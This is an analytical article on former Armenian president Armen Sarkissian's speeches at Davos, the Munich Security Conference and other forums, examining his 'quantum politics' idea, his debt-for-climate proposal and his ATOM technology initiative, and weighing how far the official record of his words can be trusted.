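# Armen Sarkissian's speeches at Davos and other international forums on technology and governance

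## The speaker, the forums and the record of his speeches

Armen Sarkissian is an Armenian theoretical physicist and diplomat who served as his country's president from April 2018 to February 2022. In those years he spoke at many international meetings. The best known are the annual Davos meeting of the World Economic Forum (WEF), a Swiss-based organisation that brings together politicians and business leaders, and the Munich Security Conference, a similar gathering on defence and foreign policy. He argued there that the internet had changed politics so deeply that parties, parliaments and periodic elections no longer explained it, a condition he called "quantum politics". He also argued that small countries such as Armenia could gain from new technology, including artificial intelligence.

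Sarkissian began his career as a physicist. According to his official biography, the Office of the President of Armenia's *The fourth President of the Republic of Armenia*, he was a professor of physics at Yerevan State University until 1990, founded a unit there for the computer modelling of complex systems, and worked at Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy in 1984–85. After Armenia became independent in 1991, he became a diplomat, first in London and then also in Brussels and at the Vatican. He became prime minister in November 1996, but a cancer diagnosis ended his term after a few months. He then spent more than a decade advising companies such as BP, Alcatel and Bank of America Merrill Lynch, and returned to London as ambassador in 2013.

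Sarkissian, who used the vocabulary of quantum mechanics to talk about politics, had trained as a physicist but had not worked as one for almost thirty years. He acknowledged this in a 2019 interview with the Financial Times, which his office reposted as *The moment you stop learning, you die* (2019). He said that research physicists, like concert pianists, lose their skill without daily practice, and the work becomes a hobby.

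Sarkissian knew Davos long before he was president. In 2008 the World Economic Forum (WEF) set up a network of expert panels called Global Agenda Councils, and he was the first chair of the energy security council, as the WEF's author page *Armen Sarkissian* confirms. Oksana Myshlovska, who helped to run the network, described it in *Jobs and the Future of Work* (Myshlovska, 2011) as more than 1,000 people from business, government, universities and civil society, who met three times a year online and once in the United Arab Emirates. The WEF's 2009 report on the councils lists thirteen members under Sarkissian, including Fatih Birol, then chief economist of the International Energy Agency, and marks Sarkissian as registered for that year's Davos meeting. His council wanted shared management of strategic oil reserves and a universal carbon price, and it proposed to begin by strengthening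 existing international bodies. These proposals were much more conventional than what he told audiences a decade later, that classical institutions were losing their importance and their use.

### What the presidency allowed

Armenia became a parliamentary republic after a referendum in 2015, and the president's post has since been largely ceremonial, according to DW's *Armenian president resigns over lack of powers* (2022). Under the constitution, in the English text on ARLIS, the country's legal database, parliament elects the president for a single seven-year term, and the president may not belong to a party while in office. The government develops and carries out foreign policy. The prime minister sets its main directions and heads the Security Council. The president concludes treaties only on the government's recommendation and appoints ambassadors only on the prime minister's.

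The president also has no veto. When parliament passes a law, the president has 21 days to sign it or ask the Constitutional Court whether it complies with the constitution. If the court upholds the law and the president still will not sign it, the speaker of parliament signs it instead.

As head of state, Sarkissian could accept invitations abroad, meet other heads of state and company executives, and put forward ideas, but he could not commit Armenia to those ideas. When he suggested a club of small, successful states, or a scheme for indebted countries to plant trees instead of repaying their loans, he was speaking as a well-connected individual. Only the government could have made either proposal Armenian policy.

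The division of labour between President Sarkissian and Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan was visible at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020. Armenpress, the state news agency, reported Pashinyan's attendance in *Munich Security Conference 2020 kicks off* (2020). According to The Armenian Weekly, a newspaper of the Armenian diaspora, Sarkissian gave a keynote address on quantum politics, while Pashinyan met with other leaders.

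Sarkissian came to resent the arrangement. When he resigned, he wrote in *The Statement of the President of the Republic Armen Sarkissian* (Sarkissian, 2022) that he had accepted the job on the basis of a proposal under which the presidency would gain tools to influence foreign policy, investment and relations with the diaspora, and would help build a new scientific and high-tech environment. Serzh Sargsyan, the outgoing president who offered him the post, had made a similar request on television in January 2018. Mass protests drove Sargsyan from power within weeks of Sarkissian's inauguration, and the presidency never gained those tools. Sarkissian's complaint about the office was accurate, but its limits were already in the constitution when he accepted, and he had only a promise that he would be given more influence.

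### Classical politics, quantum politics and the virtual world

Sarkissian used "classical politics" to mean politics conducted through organised groups, such as nations, religions, parties and parliaments. It changes slowly and fairly predictably, and voters have their say once every four or five years.

Sarkissian used the phrase "quantum politics" to describe what happens when connected individuals act for themselves. Any of them can have an effect by posting an opinion on social media, and events move fast and look random. He compared these individuals to particles in quantum physics, where physicists can calculate the odds of an outcome but often cannot predict which one will occur. He told his audience in Munich that he meant the phrase figuratively.

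Sarkissian uses "the virtual world" to mean the part of people's lives spent online. He says it has no borders and almost no rules, and that it keeps growing at the expense of material life.

He gave an everyday example at the same Munich discussion, which his office reported in *President Armen Sarkissian spoke as a keynote speaker at the discussions* (Office of the President of Armenia, 2020). An Armenian in Pasadena, California, comes home in the evening and, instead of watching *Game of Thrones*, goes on Facebook and advises the government in Yerevan on taxes. Thousands of others do the same, and a minister who takes online life seriously starts to read the comments as a message from the public, although many come from fake accounts. The government then passes a tax law that does not apply to the man in Pasadena, who pays his taxes in the United States.

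### The forums

As president, Sarkissian took part in at least these international forums:

| Date | Forum | His part |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 September 2018 | Summit of Minds, Chamonix | Keynote speaker |
| 22 October 2018 | UN World Investment Forum, Geneva | Guest of honour at the opening |
| About 1 November 2018 | Munich Security Conference core group, Minsk | Spoke on regional conflicts |
| Late November 2018 | Munich Security Conference discussion, Berlin | Remarks on global security |
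| January 2019 | Abu Dhabi Sustainability Week | Statement to heads of delegations |
| February 2019 | Munich Security Conference | Attended |
| 5–7 April 2019 | World Economic Forum meeting, Jordan | Attended |
| May 2019 | Astana Economic Forum, Kazakhstan | Statement at the opening |
| 27 June 2019 | Crans Montana Forum, Geneva | Took part in the opening; spoke on small states |
| 24 September 2019 | Cybertech Europe, Rome | Remarks on cyber security |
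| January 2020 | Abu Dhabi Sustainability Week | Took part |
| 20–23 January 2020 | World Economic Forum annual meeting, Davos | Keynote speaker on an inequality panel |
| February 2020 | Munich Security Conference | Keynote on quantum politics |
| 28 September 2020 | CYBERSEC 2020 | Opening statement |
| 17–18 September 2021 | Summit of Minds, Chamonix | Keynote, then a panel on geopolitics |
| 23 October 2021 | Armenian Summit of Minds, Dilijan | Remarks on the "quantum world" |

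In 2018 he was mostly promoting Armenia to investors. His office called the Chamonix summit the "Little Davos" in *President will participate at the annual Summit of Minds in Chamonix* (Office of the President of Armenia, 2018). The summit dealt that year with economic trends and investment. He had lunch there with people from more than two dozen companies and funds, including Google and Nestlé, and presented his country as a bridge between the European Union and the Russian-led Eurasian economic bloc. A month later, he handed an award to India's investment agency in Geneva and toured the Armenian pavilion.

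Sarkissian was using quantum vocabulary by January 2019. Panorama.am's *We are entering the period of quantum behavior of politics* (2019) reported him telling delegation heads in Abu Dhabi that globalisation had not stopped, as some thought, but had turned from a macro-process into a micro-process. A year later, when he left for Munich, his office announced in *At the Munich Security Conference President Armen Sarkissian will participate* (Office of the President of Armenia, 2020) that he would present "his quantum theory".

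He also became a regular at security meetings, where the subject often concerned Armenia more directly. In Minsk he answered an Azerbaijani delegate over Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan disputed, as Armenpress reported in *It's important not only to talk about peace, but also to act*. Wolfgang Ischinger, the conference's head, attended the Berlin discussion, which Armedia covered in *President Sarkissian in Berlin Participated to the Global Security Discussions*. The security meetings also included the two cyber security conferences. The one in Rome drew over 5,000 people, according to the Office of the President of Armenia's *President Armen Sarkissian take part of Cyber Thech Europe 2019* (2019). At CYBERSEC the following year, he asked that smaller countries join a dialogue that the superpowers were otherwise having among themselves, according to the Office's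 *President Sarkissian participated at the major international CYBERSEC2020 event on cyber security* (2020).

Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh in the autumn of 2020, and much of what he said afterward was about the war. In his Chamonix keynote of September 2021, he spoke of the 44 days of fighting and the courage of the Armenian soldiers (Office of the President of Armenia, *They were about 20 years old and heroically defended their Homeland*, 2021). He returned to Nagorno-Karabakh at a panel the next day (Office of the President of Armenia, *We must build a strong state*, 2021). He still spoke about the theory, and in October he presented the preface of a book he had just finished with his son Hayk, "Introducing a Quantum World", at the University of Bologna (Office of the President of Armenia, *We are at a turning point in our history*, 2021). Two weeks later he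 opened his remarks in Dilijan, an Armenian spa town, with the same phrase (Armenpress, *Recent events will reshape regional geopolitics*).

### How far the wording can be trusted

Most of the English record of these speeches comes from Sarkissian's own office, and Armenian news agencies relayed it, so the same quotation in two outlets often comes from one source. Armenpress' *Armenian President attends opening of World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland* (2020) credits the presidential office and repeats its text almost word for word. Another Armenpress item, *President Sarkissian to participate in Munich Security Conference* (2020), ends with the name of the person who edited and translated it.

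The official accounts are also uneven. For Chamonix in 2018, the Office of the President of Armenia's *President participated at the Summit of Minds* (2018) reports that the audience received his ideas warmly but does not quote him. For Davos in 2020, the Office of the President of Armenia's *Working visit of the President Armen Sarkissian to the Swiss Confederation* (2020) covers several days on one page, with long passages from a business lunch and from a panel with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Because the themes overlap, a reader can easily attribute to the panel something he said at lunch.

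Passages in quotation marks may not be exact either. Klaus Schwab, the WEF's founder, invited Sarkissian to Davos by letter, and the office printed an extract in *The founder and Executive Chairman of the World Economic Forum Klaus Schwab* (Office of the President of Armenia, 2019). In it Schwab recalls that Sarkissian "chaired the first" energy security council and asks him to lead discussions on technology, in particular "the quantum-related agenda". Below the letter, the office adds that Schwab had said in a conversation the month before that he wanted to hear about quantum politics. In January 2020 the office again quoted a letter from Schwab, in *At the invitation of the founder and President* (Office of the President of Armenia, 2020). This version calls Sarkissian the council's "first president" and includes quantum politics in the quoted text. It may come from a different passage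 or a second letter, but it seems more likely that the original letter was translated into Armenian and back, and that the request from the conversation was added along the way. The difference matters because only the later version has the head of the WEF asking for quantum politics in writing.

The Davos account contains a smaller sign of the same thing. In it, James Zhan, a director at the UN trade body UNCTAD, praises Sarkissian for his part in its "Panel of Prominent Persons". *Armenian President to chair UNCTAD Panel of Eminent Persons*, from Armenpress, gives the correct name. An UNCTAD director is unlikely to have got the name wrong in English.

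Even the resignation statement exists in more than one English version. The version on the president's website calls Armenians "authors" of their own defeats, while The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *President Armen Sarkissian Resigns*, which credits that website, calls them "culprits". The sense is the same in both. The official accounts are therefore generally good evidence of what he argued, but not for any point that depends on a single word.

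Some of the record can be checked against outside sources. The Financial Times reporter explained the difference between classical and quantum politics after two lunches with Sarkissian, and the explanation agrees with what his office published from Munich eight months later. For Geneva in 2018, the organiser's page, UNCTAD's *Leaders must 'walk the talk' at World Investment Forum* (2018), names him among the guests of honour and puts attendance at more than 6,000. The Office of the President of Armenia's *President participated at the opening of the World Investment Forum in Geneva* (2018) puts it at over 4,000. UNCTAD streamed the opening on Facebook and UN Web TV broadcast it, but the footage is unlikely to shed light on his ideas, because neither page mentions a speech by him at the opening. The remarks that Armenpress announced in *Armenian president on three-day Switzerland trip for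 World Investment Forum 2018* (2018) were for a separate leaders' assembly on the sidelines.

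## Davos, January 2020

Klaus Schwab invited Sarkissian to Davos to talk about quantum technologies, quantum politics and the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Schwab's phrase for the present wave of digital, biological and AI technologies. In his letter, which the Office of the President of Armenia published in November 2019, Schwab wrote that the World Economic Forum considered Sarkissian a "visionary" of that revolution. On 20 January 2020, as Sarkissian left for Switzerland, the Office announced that he would speak about global risks, quantum technologies and the "quantum behavior of politics", but did not mention inequality.

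The next day, the Office of the President of Armenia published his remarks from the panel "Balancing Domestic and Global Inequality" in *President Armen Sarkissian as a keynote speaker participated* (2020). The other keynote speaker was Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, former chief economist of the World Bank and author of *The Price of Inequality*.

Sarkissian's subject suited the meeting. According to the World Economic Forum's *Stakeholder Capitalism* (2020), the press release for the meeting, the organisers wanted companies to serve society as well as their shareholders, and so help to overcome income inequality, social division and the climate crisis. They expected nearly 3,000 participants, including 53 heads of state or government. The release names about thirty leading politicians, including Donald Trump and the president of Mongolia, but not Sarkissian.

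Searches turn up no World Economic Forum (WEF) page for the panel. The WEF planned nearly 400 sessions and said it would livestream about a third of them, according to *Who's coming to Davos 2020, and everything else you need to know*. Its list of televised sessions, *Annual Meeting 2020 Media Sessions*, does not include the panel. Most sessions were not broadcast, so this is no reason to doubt that the panel took place. But Sarkissian's office is the only source for what he said, and it published nothing that Stiglitz said in reply.

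The office also claimed that the 2020 report on global risks had made inequality the main risk, and that the panel took this as its starting point. The report did not rank inequality first. In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), survey respondents ranked "economic confrontations" and "domestic political polarization" as the top risks for 2020. Over ten years, they ranked failure to deal with climate change first by impact, and the five risks they thought most likely were all environmental. A WEF article, *Top risks are environmental, but ignore economics and they'll be harder to* (2020), called the absence of economic risks from the top five "worrying".

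The risks report mentions inequality only as background. Its summary lists financial inequality among the pressures on the world economy, and in the preface the World Economic Forum (WEF) mentions citizens protesting against systems that make inequality worse. Sarkissian's office may have confused the report with *Geo-Economics and Politics* (2020), a WEF preview of the meeting that called income inequality one of the biggest trends in the global economy.

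### From physics to Facebook

Sarkissian began by thanking Stiglitz. As prime minister in 1996, he had disagreed with World Bank officials about how to reduce poverty, because he thought the answer was development. He said an article by Stiglitz on globalisation had inspired him in that argument.

He then turned to quantum politics, which he said he had set out in a 600-page book that would appear soon. If this was the book whose preface he presented in Bologna in October 2021, he did not finish it until shortly before then.

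His argument started from the history of physics. A hundred years ago, he said, scientists could explain classical phenomena but then ran into processes that made no sense to them. He said Einstein, Heisenberg and Feynman "didn't create anything" but changed how people understood physics, and he thinks society now needs a similar change of outlook. In his comparison, people are the elementary particles, living in both a material world and a virtual one. His chronology is loose, because Feynman was a small child in 1920. When Sarkissian retold the story at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, he named Max Planck instead of Feynman, according to Armenpress' *COP26* (2021), and Planck fits the period much better.

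Sarkissian told the panel that democracy was changing too. Instead of waiting years for the next election, he said, "you are voting daily on the Facebook page". He was presumably describing how opinion reaches politicians, since activity on Facebook doesn't formally decide who holds office. He said he was excited by the new world. Stiglitz was much gloomier about Facebook. In a column on Columbia Business School's website after the meeting, he wrote that the company was willing to be a platform for disinformation and political manipulation whatever the consequences for democracy.

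Sarkissian also said that this new world had no regulations. He meant both that people do not understand how it works and that it lacks social rules. He did not suggest any rules in Davos. He called the problem a "marvelous task" for scientists.

### Planting trees instead of repaying debt

So far he had said almost nothing about inequality. He came closest to it with a proposal for indebted countries. He asked the audience to imagine a big country ready to invest $1 billion in fighting climate change, and a smaller one that owes $500 million. Their leaders agree that the smaller country will spend part of what it owes on planting trees and becoming greener. The big country can then show that it has put hundreds of millions of dollars into "green bonds". The smaller country has done the world a favour and can borrow another $500 million.

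The scheme makes most sense if the smaller country owes its debt to the big one. The big country then gives up $500 million in repayments and counts this as half of its $1 billion, leaving $500 million to invest elsewhere. The smaller country still has to find its $500 million, but it spends the money at home. Leaving interest aside, a country that was due to repay $50 million a year for ten years would instead spend that amount on forests each year, and at the end it would owe nothing. If it then borrowed another $500 million, its debt would return to the original level, but it would still have the forests.

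Sarkissian did not clearly explain how the larger country would get credit for the trees. In the official English text, the smaller country "will give that loan to a larger country", which makes no sense if the larger country is the lender. He may have meant that the smaller country would give the larger one proof of its spending, perhaps as the green bonds. But a bond is a debt, and he did not say who would issue, buy or repay it.

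He also never said that the smaller country owed its money to the big one. He mentioned debts to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank as well as debts between countries. If the smaller country owed the $500 million to the IMF, either the IMF would have to agree to lose the money or the big country would have to pay it. In his proposal, the smaller country would spend only "part" of the debt on trees, and he did not say what would happen to the rest. The translation may explain some of these gaps, but not his failure to specify who would pay.

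By December 2020 the idea was called the "Debt-for-Climate Swap" and had a clearer purpose. Sarkissian told a climate summit that the money could go towards the debtor country's own pledges under the Paris Agreement, as the Office of the President of Armenia (2020) reported. At COP26, he presented a "renewed" version as a new instrument of climate finance. According to an article in the Diplomatic Courier, however, governments had tested similar swaps since the 1980s, and between 1987 and 2003 these had raised only about $1 billion for the environment, as much as the big country in his example was ready to invest by itself.

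Work on the idea continued in Armenia after Sarkissian left office. The Armenian climate website nature-ic.am published *Application of debt for climate swap mechanism in Armenia* (2024), a study of the country's debt and its main creditor governments, and then *Roadmap of Debt-for-Climate Swap Implementation in Armenia* (2024), which covers the legal and financial arrangements that Sarkissian left out in Davos. Both are planning documents, so Armenia was still working out how to introduce such a swap more than two years after he resigned.

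### Robots, start-ups and small states

Sarkissian spent the rest of the speech on technology. He said uncertainty creates opportunities, and that small countries can take them because "in the technological sense, we all start from the same point". He then listed Armenia's advantages, including its physicists, mathematicians and teaching of programming. But if Armenia has these advantages, countries do not all start from the same point. He also did not discuss areas where small countries start behind, such as capital.

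His main example was the car. He said that in "five, 10, or 20 years" a shopper would go to a shopping centre, where two robots would assemble an electric car from 3,000 components before the shopper had finished buying food for a child. In January 2025, the earliest of those dates, carmakers were still building cars in factories. He meant the example to show that cheap labour and large factories would matter less and know-how would matter more, which would help a country like Armenia. The official text does not say what would happen to the factory workers, although the panel was about inequality.

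Sarkissian expected start-ups to define the future. He said that people in an industrial company go from university to engineer, senior engineer and eventually vice-president, whereas in a start-up the idea itself is the most powerful tool. He wanted to make landlocked Armenia a "harbor" in the global ocean of information, and acknowledged that this would bring risks involving data and regulation. He also asked whether there would one day be a marketplace for ideas and whether anyone could regulate it, but did not answer either question.

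Sarkissian mentioned artificial intelligence once in the speech, near the end. He said that countries should develop tourism, culture and everything else in parallel, on the basis of new technologies and AI. His example was Rwanda's e-governance, but putting government services online does not require AI. He finished by calling himself a great optimist and predicting that the world would belong to young people and not to businessmen.

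### The business lunch and ATOM

He spoke further about AI at a lunch the Switzerland-Armenia Chamber of Commerce organised for Swiss and Swiss-Armenian entrepreneurs during the visit. The Office of the President of Armenia published long excerpts from the event. James Zhan of UNCTAD, whose division had written a report on Armenia's investment climate free of charge at Sarkissian's request, spoke before him. Zhan thought Armenia could become a regional business hub and make progress in IT and AI, and he also saw potential in farming, textiles, wine and tourism.

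Sarkissian told the entrepreneurs that Armenia had to create a culture intolerant of corruption and move from an oligarchic economy to a more open one. He then made a case for small countries that resembled his argument on the panel. He said the world had discovered "how powerful small can be" and gave the example of AI in the form of a mathematical program. He also said that the richest and the weakest become equal at every new start, which he saw as an advantage for Armenians.

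He also said that AI gave Armenians scattered around the world a good way to connect, but he did not explain how. Just before this, he had talked about Armenians abroad who advise the country, like the man in Pasadena in his Munich example, but they needed only the internet, not AI, to do so.

Sarkissian named Abu Dhabi, Doha and Israel as proof that a small country can be powerful, and Rwanda as one that was growing. He told the entrepreneurs about his plan for a club of such countries. But Abu Dhabi and Doha grew rich on oil and gas, which Armenia does not have, as he said a few minutes later. He argued that Armenia's clean water was a better resource, and that the country should sell itself to the world as a home of healthy food and clean air.

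The most concrete plan he presented at the lunch was ATOM, short for "Advanced Tomorrow", his presidential initiative for a technology centre in Armenia. It had three parts:

- an attraction for tourists, which he called a Disneyland of the future, with a museum where visitors could see what tomorrow would look like
- a platform for science and business, where large companies from Europe, the United States, Russia, India and China would work on mathematical modelling and AI
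- an educational part, which he did not describe

Sarkissian promoted ATOM to companies throughout the trip. The official account covers ten of his meetings with companies, funds and politicians, and lists AI as a subject of four.

| Meeting | AI recorded? | Other subjects recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Thales, in Zurich | Yes | ATOM, data management |
| Microsoft | Yes | ATOM, mathematical modelling, education |
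| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Yes | ATOM, nuclear fuel and waste |
| Siemens | Yes | ATOM, mathematical modelling, large-scale data |
| Apple | No | IT, digital technologies, innovation |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | No | Development projects, financial markets, IT |
| Qatar Investment Authority | No | Health, science, technology, food security |
| Prime minister of Georgia | No | High technology, agriculture, food |
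| President of Iraqi Kurdistan | No | IT, e-governance, tourism, universities |
| President of the Swiss National Council | No | Technology, science, food security |

The four entries that mention AI are also the only four that mention ATOM. The Mitsubishi entry mentions AI only in describing ATOM's purpose. Sarkissian therefore seems to have raised AI with companies mostly as part of his pitch for the centre, though the entries are only a few sentences long and he could also have discussed it with Apple's Tim Cook.

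The results were modest. Microsoft was interested and agreed to sign a memorandum soon. Mitsubishi agreed that it could become a partner, and Siemens agreed that the two sides could cooperate. The account mentions no contract or sum of money for any of the three companies.

### How the press covered the visit

Armenpress' *President Sarkissian travels to Switzerland for Davos meeting* (2020) announced a keynote by Sarkissian on quantum technology and the quantum behaviour of politics. PanARMENIAN's *Armenia President a keynote speaker at Davos 2020* (2020) repeated the announcement from the president's office almost word for word, and neither article mentioned inequality.

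After the panel, the Armenian-American newspaper Asbarez reported that Sarkissian had delivered a keynote address "entitled 'Balancing Global and Domestic Inequality'", which was the panel's title. It described the speech using the list of quantum topics from the advance announcement. Asbarez did not mention the debt proposal or the robots, so its reporter had probably not heard the speech or read the official text.

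Searches found no report of the speech by a large international outlet. The only report they found outside the Armenian press is *South Caucasus leaders at the World Economic Forum*, from Caucasus Watch, a German-based website on the region. It too drew on the official announcement, and its English version of Schwab's letter differs from both versions that Sarkissian's office published.

### The WEF meeting in Jordan

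Sarkissian had spoken nine months earlier at a WEF regional meeting on the Middle East and North Africa, held at the Dead Sea in Jordan. Its main topics included climate change, youth unemployment and the Fourth Industrial Revolution, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). Abdullah II (2019) welcomed Armenia's head of state in *Opening the World Economic Forum on the Middle East and North Africa*, which independently confirms that Sarkissian was there.

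In Jordan he spoke about energy, on which he had once chaired a WEF council. The Office of the President of Armenia's *At the World Economic Forum President Sarkissian spoke about Armenia's energy resources* (2019) has the text of his remarks, which contain nothing about quantum politics. He argued that countries should use nuclear power along with renewables, because burning coal was doing great damage and there was little time. He said Armenia's Soviet-built nuclear station had survived two earthquakes. He overstated the dangers of climate change when he said it would cause earthquakes.

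He also predicted that water would become an energy source in 50 to 100 years, and said Armenia was using only 10 or 20 percent of its water. This figure is consistent with his claim at the Davos lunch that the country produces six times more water than it consumes. He mentioned AI in one sentence, saying that countries must use it along with other new technologies.

At an informal meeting of leaders in Jordan, Sarkissian presented Armenia as a country of technology and start-ups whose main resource was its people, according to the Office of the President of Armenia's *President Armen Sarkissian's working visit to the Hashemite Kingdom of Jordan* (2019). He also met Schwab there, and they discussed Armenia's intention to work with the WEF's Fourth Industrial Revolution Center, which promotes cooperation on new technologies.

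## The claim that politics has become quantum and needs new rules

Sarkissian made his fullest case for quantum politics at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020, less than four weeks after Davos. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who coined the term "soft power", was in the audience, as was Radosław Sikorski, a former foreign minister of Poland. The text is in the Office of the President of Armenia's *President Armen Sarkissian spoke as a keynote speaker at the discussions held* (2020). The argument has five steps:

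1. People now live two lives, a material one and a virtual one. The virtual one is fast, has no borders and keeps growing.
2. Connected individuals can act together there without a party or any other organisation, so individuals gain power and institutions lose it.
3. Politicians therefore face the public's judgement every day, not once every four or five years.
4. Governments still respond with classical tools, such as national laws, border closures and bombing.
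5. These tools miss their target, and they will keep missing it until someone works out rules for the virtual world.

None of this requires physics. People clearly do spend much of their lives online, and a stranger with a phone can now reach a minister. The conclusion that ordinary laws and institutions can't cope is more doubtful.

Sarkissian's best example is a man in Pasadena who offers the government in Yerevan advice on taxes. If a minister follows comments like his, people in Yerevan get a tax law shaped by people who will never pay the tax. Elections avoid this problem because only registered voters can vote.

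But the tax law works, since it applies to people in Armenia, as parliament intended. The minister's way of finding out what the public wants is what fails, and an opinion poll of Armenian residents would be a fairly old-fashioned remedy. Sarkissian partly acknowledged this in Munich, where he said that a government had to identify its constituency and appeal to it, and that there were ways to do so.

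His claim about daily democracy became stronger over time. In December 2021 he told the Ada Lovelace Festival, a German technology event, that people vote "at least five times a day through Facebook", according to Aravot's *We must understand that we are entering a completely different era* (2021). In a 2025 lecture, UCLA's *The 2024-25 Bernard Brodie Distinguished Lecture on the Conditions of Peace*, he added that Britain had changed several prime ministers without elections, and mentioned the attacks on Boris Johnson on Facebook. Public anger did hurt Johnson, but he resigned in July 2022 after dozens of members of his government had quit, and his party chose his successor. Parties in parliamentary systems were replacing prime ministers between elections long before Facebook.

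### The virus, terrorism and the revolution

Speaking in Munich when the coronavirus was still mostly in China, Sarkissian said the world was lucky that the incubation period lasted only 14 days. If it lasted a month or two, he said, the disease could turn up in Argentina, Canada or anywhere else, and the result would be "totally quantum". He dismissed a ban on Chinese travellers as a classical solution.

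He was right to expect the virus to spread. Canada already had cases, and Argentina confirmed its first in early March. But the virus spread through air travel rather than the internet, which makes it odd evidence for the power of online life. In his Bologna speech of October 2021, he called the pandemic a consequence of the changed world and said it would never have reached the same scale thirty or forty years earlier. But the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people decades before the internet existed.

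Classical measures also worked better than Sarkissian suggested. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had very few deaths before it vaccinated most of its people. Sarkissian took a similar approach on a smaller scale. In his Financial Times essay *We need an era of quantum politics*, Sarkissian (2020) recalled that the presidential palace adopted strict rules in February 2020 and asked the Chinese ambassador to keep his distance. Critics thought this was rude to a friendly country, but he wrote that it was "better safe than sorry".

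On terrorism, he argued that attackers no longer need a party, a religious group or a territory, and that bombing Afghanistan had not solved the problem. The Taliban's return to power in 2021 supported his doubts about the bombing, but the Taliban are an armed religious movement that fights for territory, so they do not fit his account of how terrorism has changed. The gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 fits it much better, because he acted alone and streamed the attack on Facebook.

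Sarkissian returned most often to Armenia's revolution of 2018. In Munich he compared the protesters to highly charged particles that set off a chain reaction and needed no ideology. He had given a fuller version in Abu Dhabi in January 2019, according to Armenpress' *‘Swift revolutions will take place also in our daily life’*. The protest began with five people, he said, and grew to hundreds of thousands within two weeks. He called it a "Facebook" revolution that no political force had organised.

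This account leaves out Nikol Pashinyan. *President Armen Sarkissian*, an interview in the finance magazine CFI.co, describes how Pashinyan, already a politician, set out from Gyumri with a few companions and walked for 14 days to Yerevan. When Sarkissian wanted to hear the protesters' demands, he walked into the crowd and looked for Pashinyan. The movement won when the government resigned and parliament made Pashinyan prime minister.

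Sarkissian still had a point about how protests form. He told CFI.co that protesters could close a street with only a smartphone and Facebook, because people who had never met would turn up. According to the magazine, the authorities could not find the centre of the movement and so could not control it. Facebook made crowds much easier to assemble and harder to disperse. But the movement had a leader, and he used it to win an office that had existed for decades.

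Over lunch in 2019, a Financial Times interviewer asked Sarkissian whether something similar had happened in Russia in October 1917. Sarkissian conceded that it had, but said such events used to happen once every 80 years and can now happen every year. That would be a real change, but he gave no count to support it. In 1989 alone, communist rule collapsed across much of eastern Europe. Sarkissian's favourite example of an unpredictable event, which he gave to CFI.co, was the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, when hardly anyone was online.

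Sarkissian's example of Emmanuel Macron is stronger. Macron won the French presidency in 2017 by unconventional means, and a year later the "yellow vest" protesters used the same kind of online mobilisation against him. This supports Sarkissian's view that crowds connected online can quickly turn on a leader they helped bring to power. Macron nevertheless stayed in office and won again in 2022.

### A figure of speech or a theory

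In his Munich talk, Sarkissian called "quantum politics" a figurative term. But he later said that quantum mechanics explains both single particles and how they join into atoms and molecules, asked why it could not explain human society, and answered, "I believe, it can."

The official translation is rough (it calls Heisenberg "Heisenberger"), so one sentence from it is weak evidence. But Sarkissian also made the stronger claim elsewhere. In Bologna he said that "quantum" was more than a metaphor, because it also described "an actual change" in how people live. At UCLA, where he spoke in English, he said that the laws governing particles and those governing humans "should not be very different".

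Part of the "actual change" is uncontroversial, since engineers rely on quantum physics to make the chips in phones and the lasers that send data through optical cables. But this doesn't mean the people who use the phones behave like quantum particles. Historians can explain 19th-century elections without thermodynamics, even though steam engines changed the politics of that century a great deal.

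Sarkissian also told the Financial Times that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle could describe events in social life. In physics, the principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a definite position and a definite momentum, which is its mass times its velocity. If Δx is the uncertainty in position and Δp the uncertainty in momentum, then

Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

where ħ is a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For an electron the limit matters a lot. For a 70-kilogram voter whose position is known to the nearest millimetre, the unavoidable uncertainty in speed is less than 10⁻³³ metres per second. At that speed, the voter would have moved less than the width of a proton since the Big Bang.

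Voters are hard to predict for reasons other than quantum physics. They hide what they think, change their minds and copy one another. The weather is also hard to predict, and meteorologists forecast it with classical physics.

The comparison with probability is more promising, but Sarkissian did not develop it. Quantum mechanics gives physicists exact probabilities, so they can calculate how many radioactive atoms in a large sample will decay within an hour, even though they cannot predict when a particular atom will. In his 2020 essay, Sarkissian wrote that people who thought of the world as quantum would understand why events happen and could estimate how likely they were. In that essay and in his speeches in Munich, Abu Dhabi and Bologna, he calculated no such probabilities and named no event that his theory had predicted.

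He also changed his account of the individual's role. In Munich he said individuality becomes important once people are connected. At UCLA he said when a million people act together they "start behaving like a body", which reminded him of statistical physics. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas because no single molecule matters much. If crowds resemble a gas, the individual matters less than Sarkissian claimed in Munich.

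His best defence is in the CFI.co interview, where he said that he could not directly apply quantum mechanics to human society, and that he meant "a method of thinking and logic" or a mathematical method for predicting what might happen. This is sensible as advice to think in probabilities and expect small events to have large effects. But a forecaster can do both without quantum mechanics, and in making this defence he gives up the idea that quantum mechanics explains society.

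Others had tried to connect quantum physics and politics before Sarkissian. The political scientist Theodore Becker published a collection of essays called *Quantum Politics* in 1991, so Sarkissian did not coin the phrase, although Klaus Schwab and the economist Thierry Malleret credit him with it in their 2020 book *COVID-19: The Great Reset*. Armenpress' *Armenian president's brainchild theory addressed in “first policy book* reported on the book's discussion of his theory and repeated the credit. Sarkissian said in Bologna that he began to use the term in the early 2000s, at the World Economic Forum and elsewhere, and he may well have arrived at it independently. His focus on social media was new, since Becker's contributors wrote before Facebook existed.

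The political scientist Alexander Wendt went further than Sarkissian in *Quantum Mind and Social Science* (2015). He argued that consciousness is literally a quantum phenomenon and that people are "walking wave functions" (a wave function is the mathematical description of a quantum system). The usual objection is that delicate quantum states break down almost instantly in anything as warm and wet as a brain. Wendt's theory is therefore very speculative, but it gives a reason why quantum mechanics might apply to people. Sarkissian's reason was that people are part of nature, but this is also true of bridges, which engineers build using Newton's laws rather than quantum mechanics.

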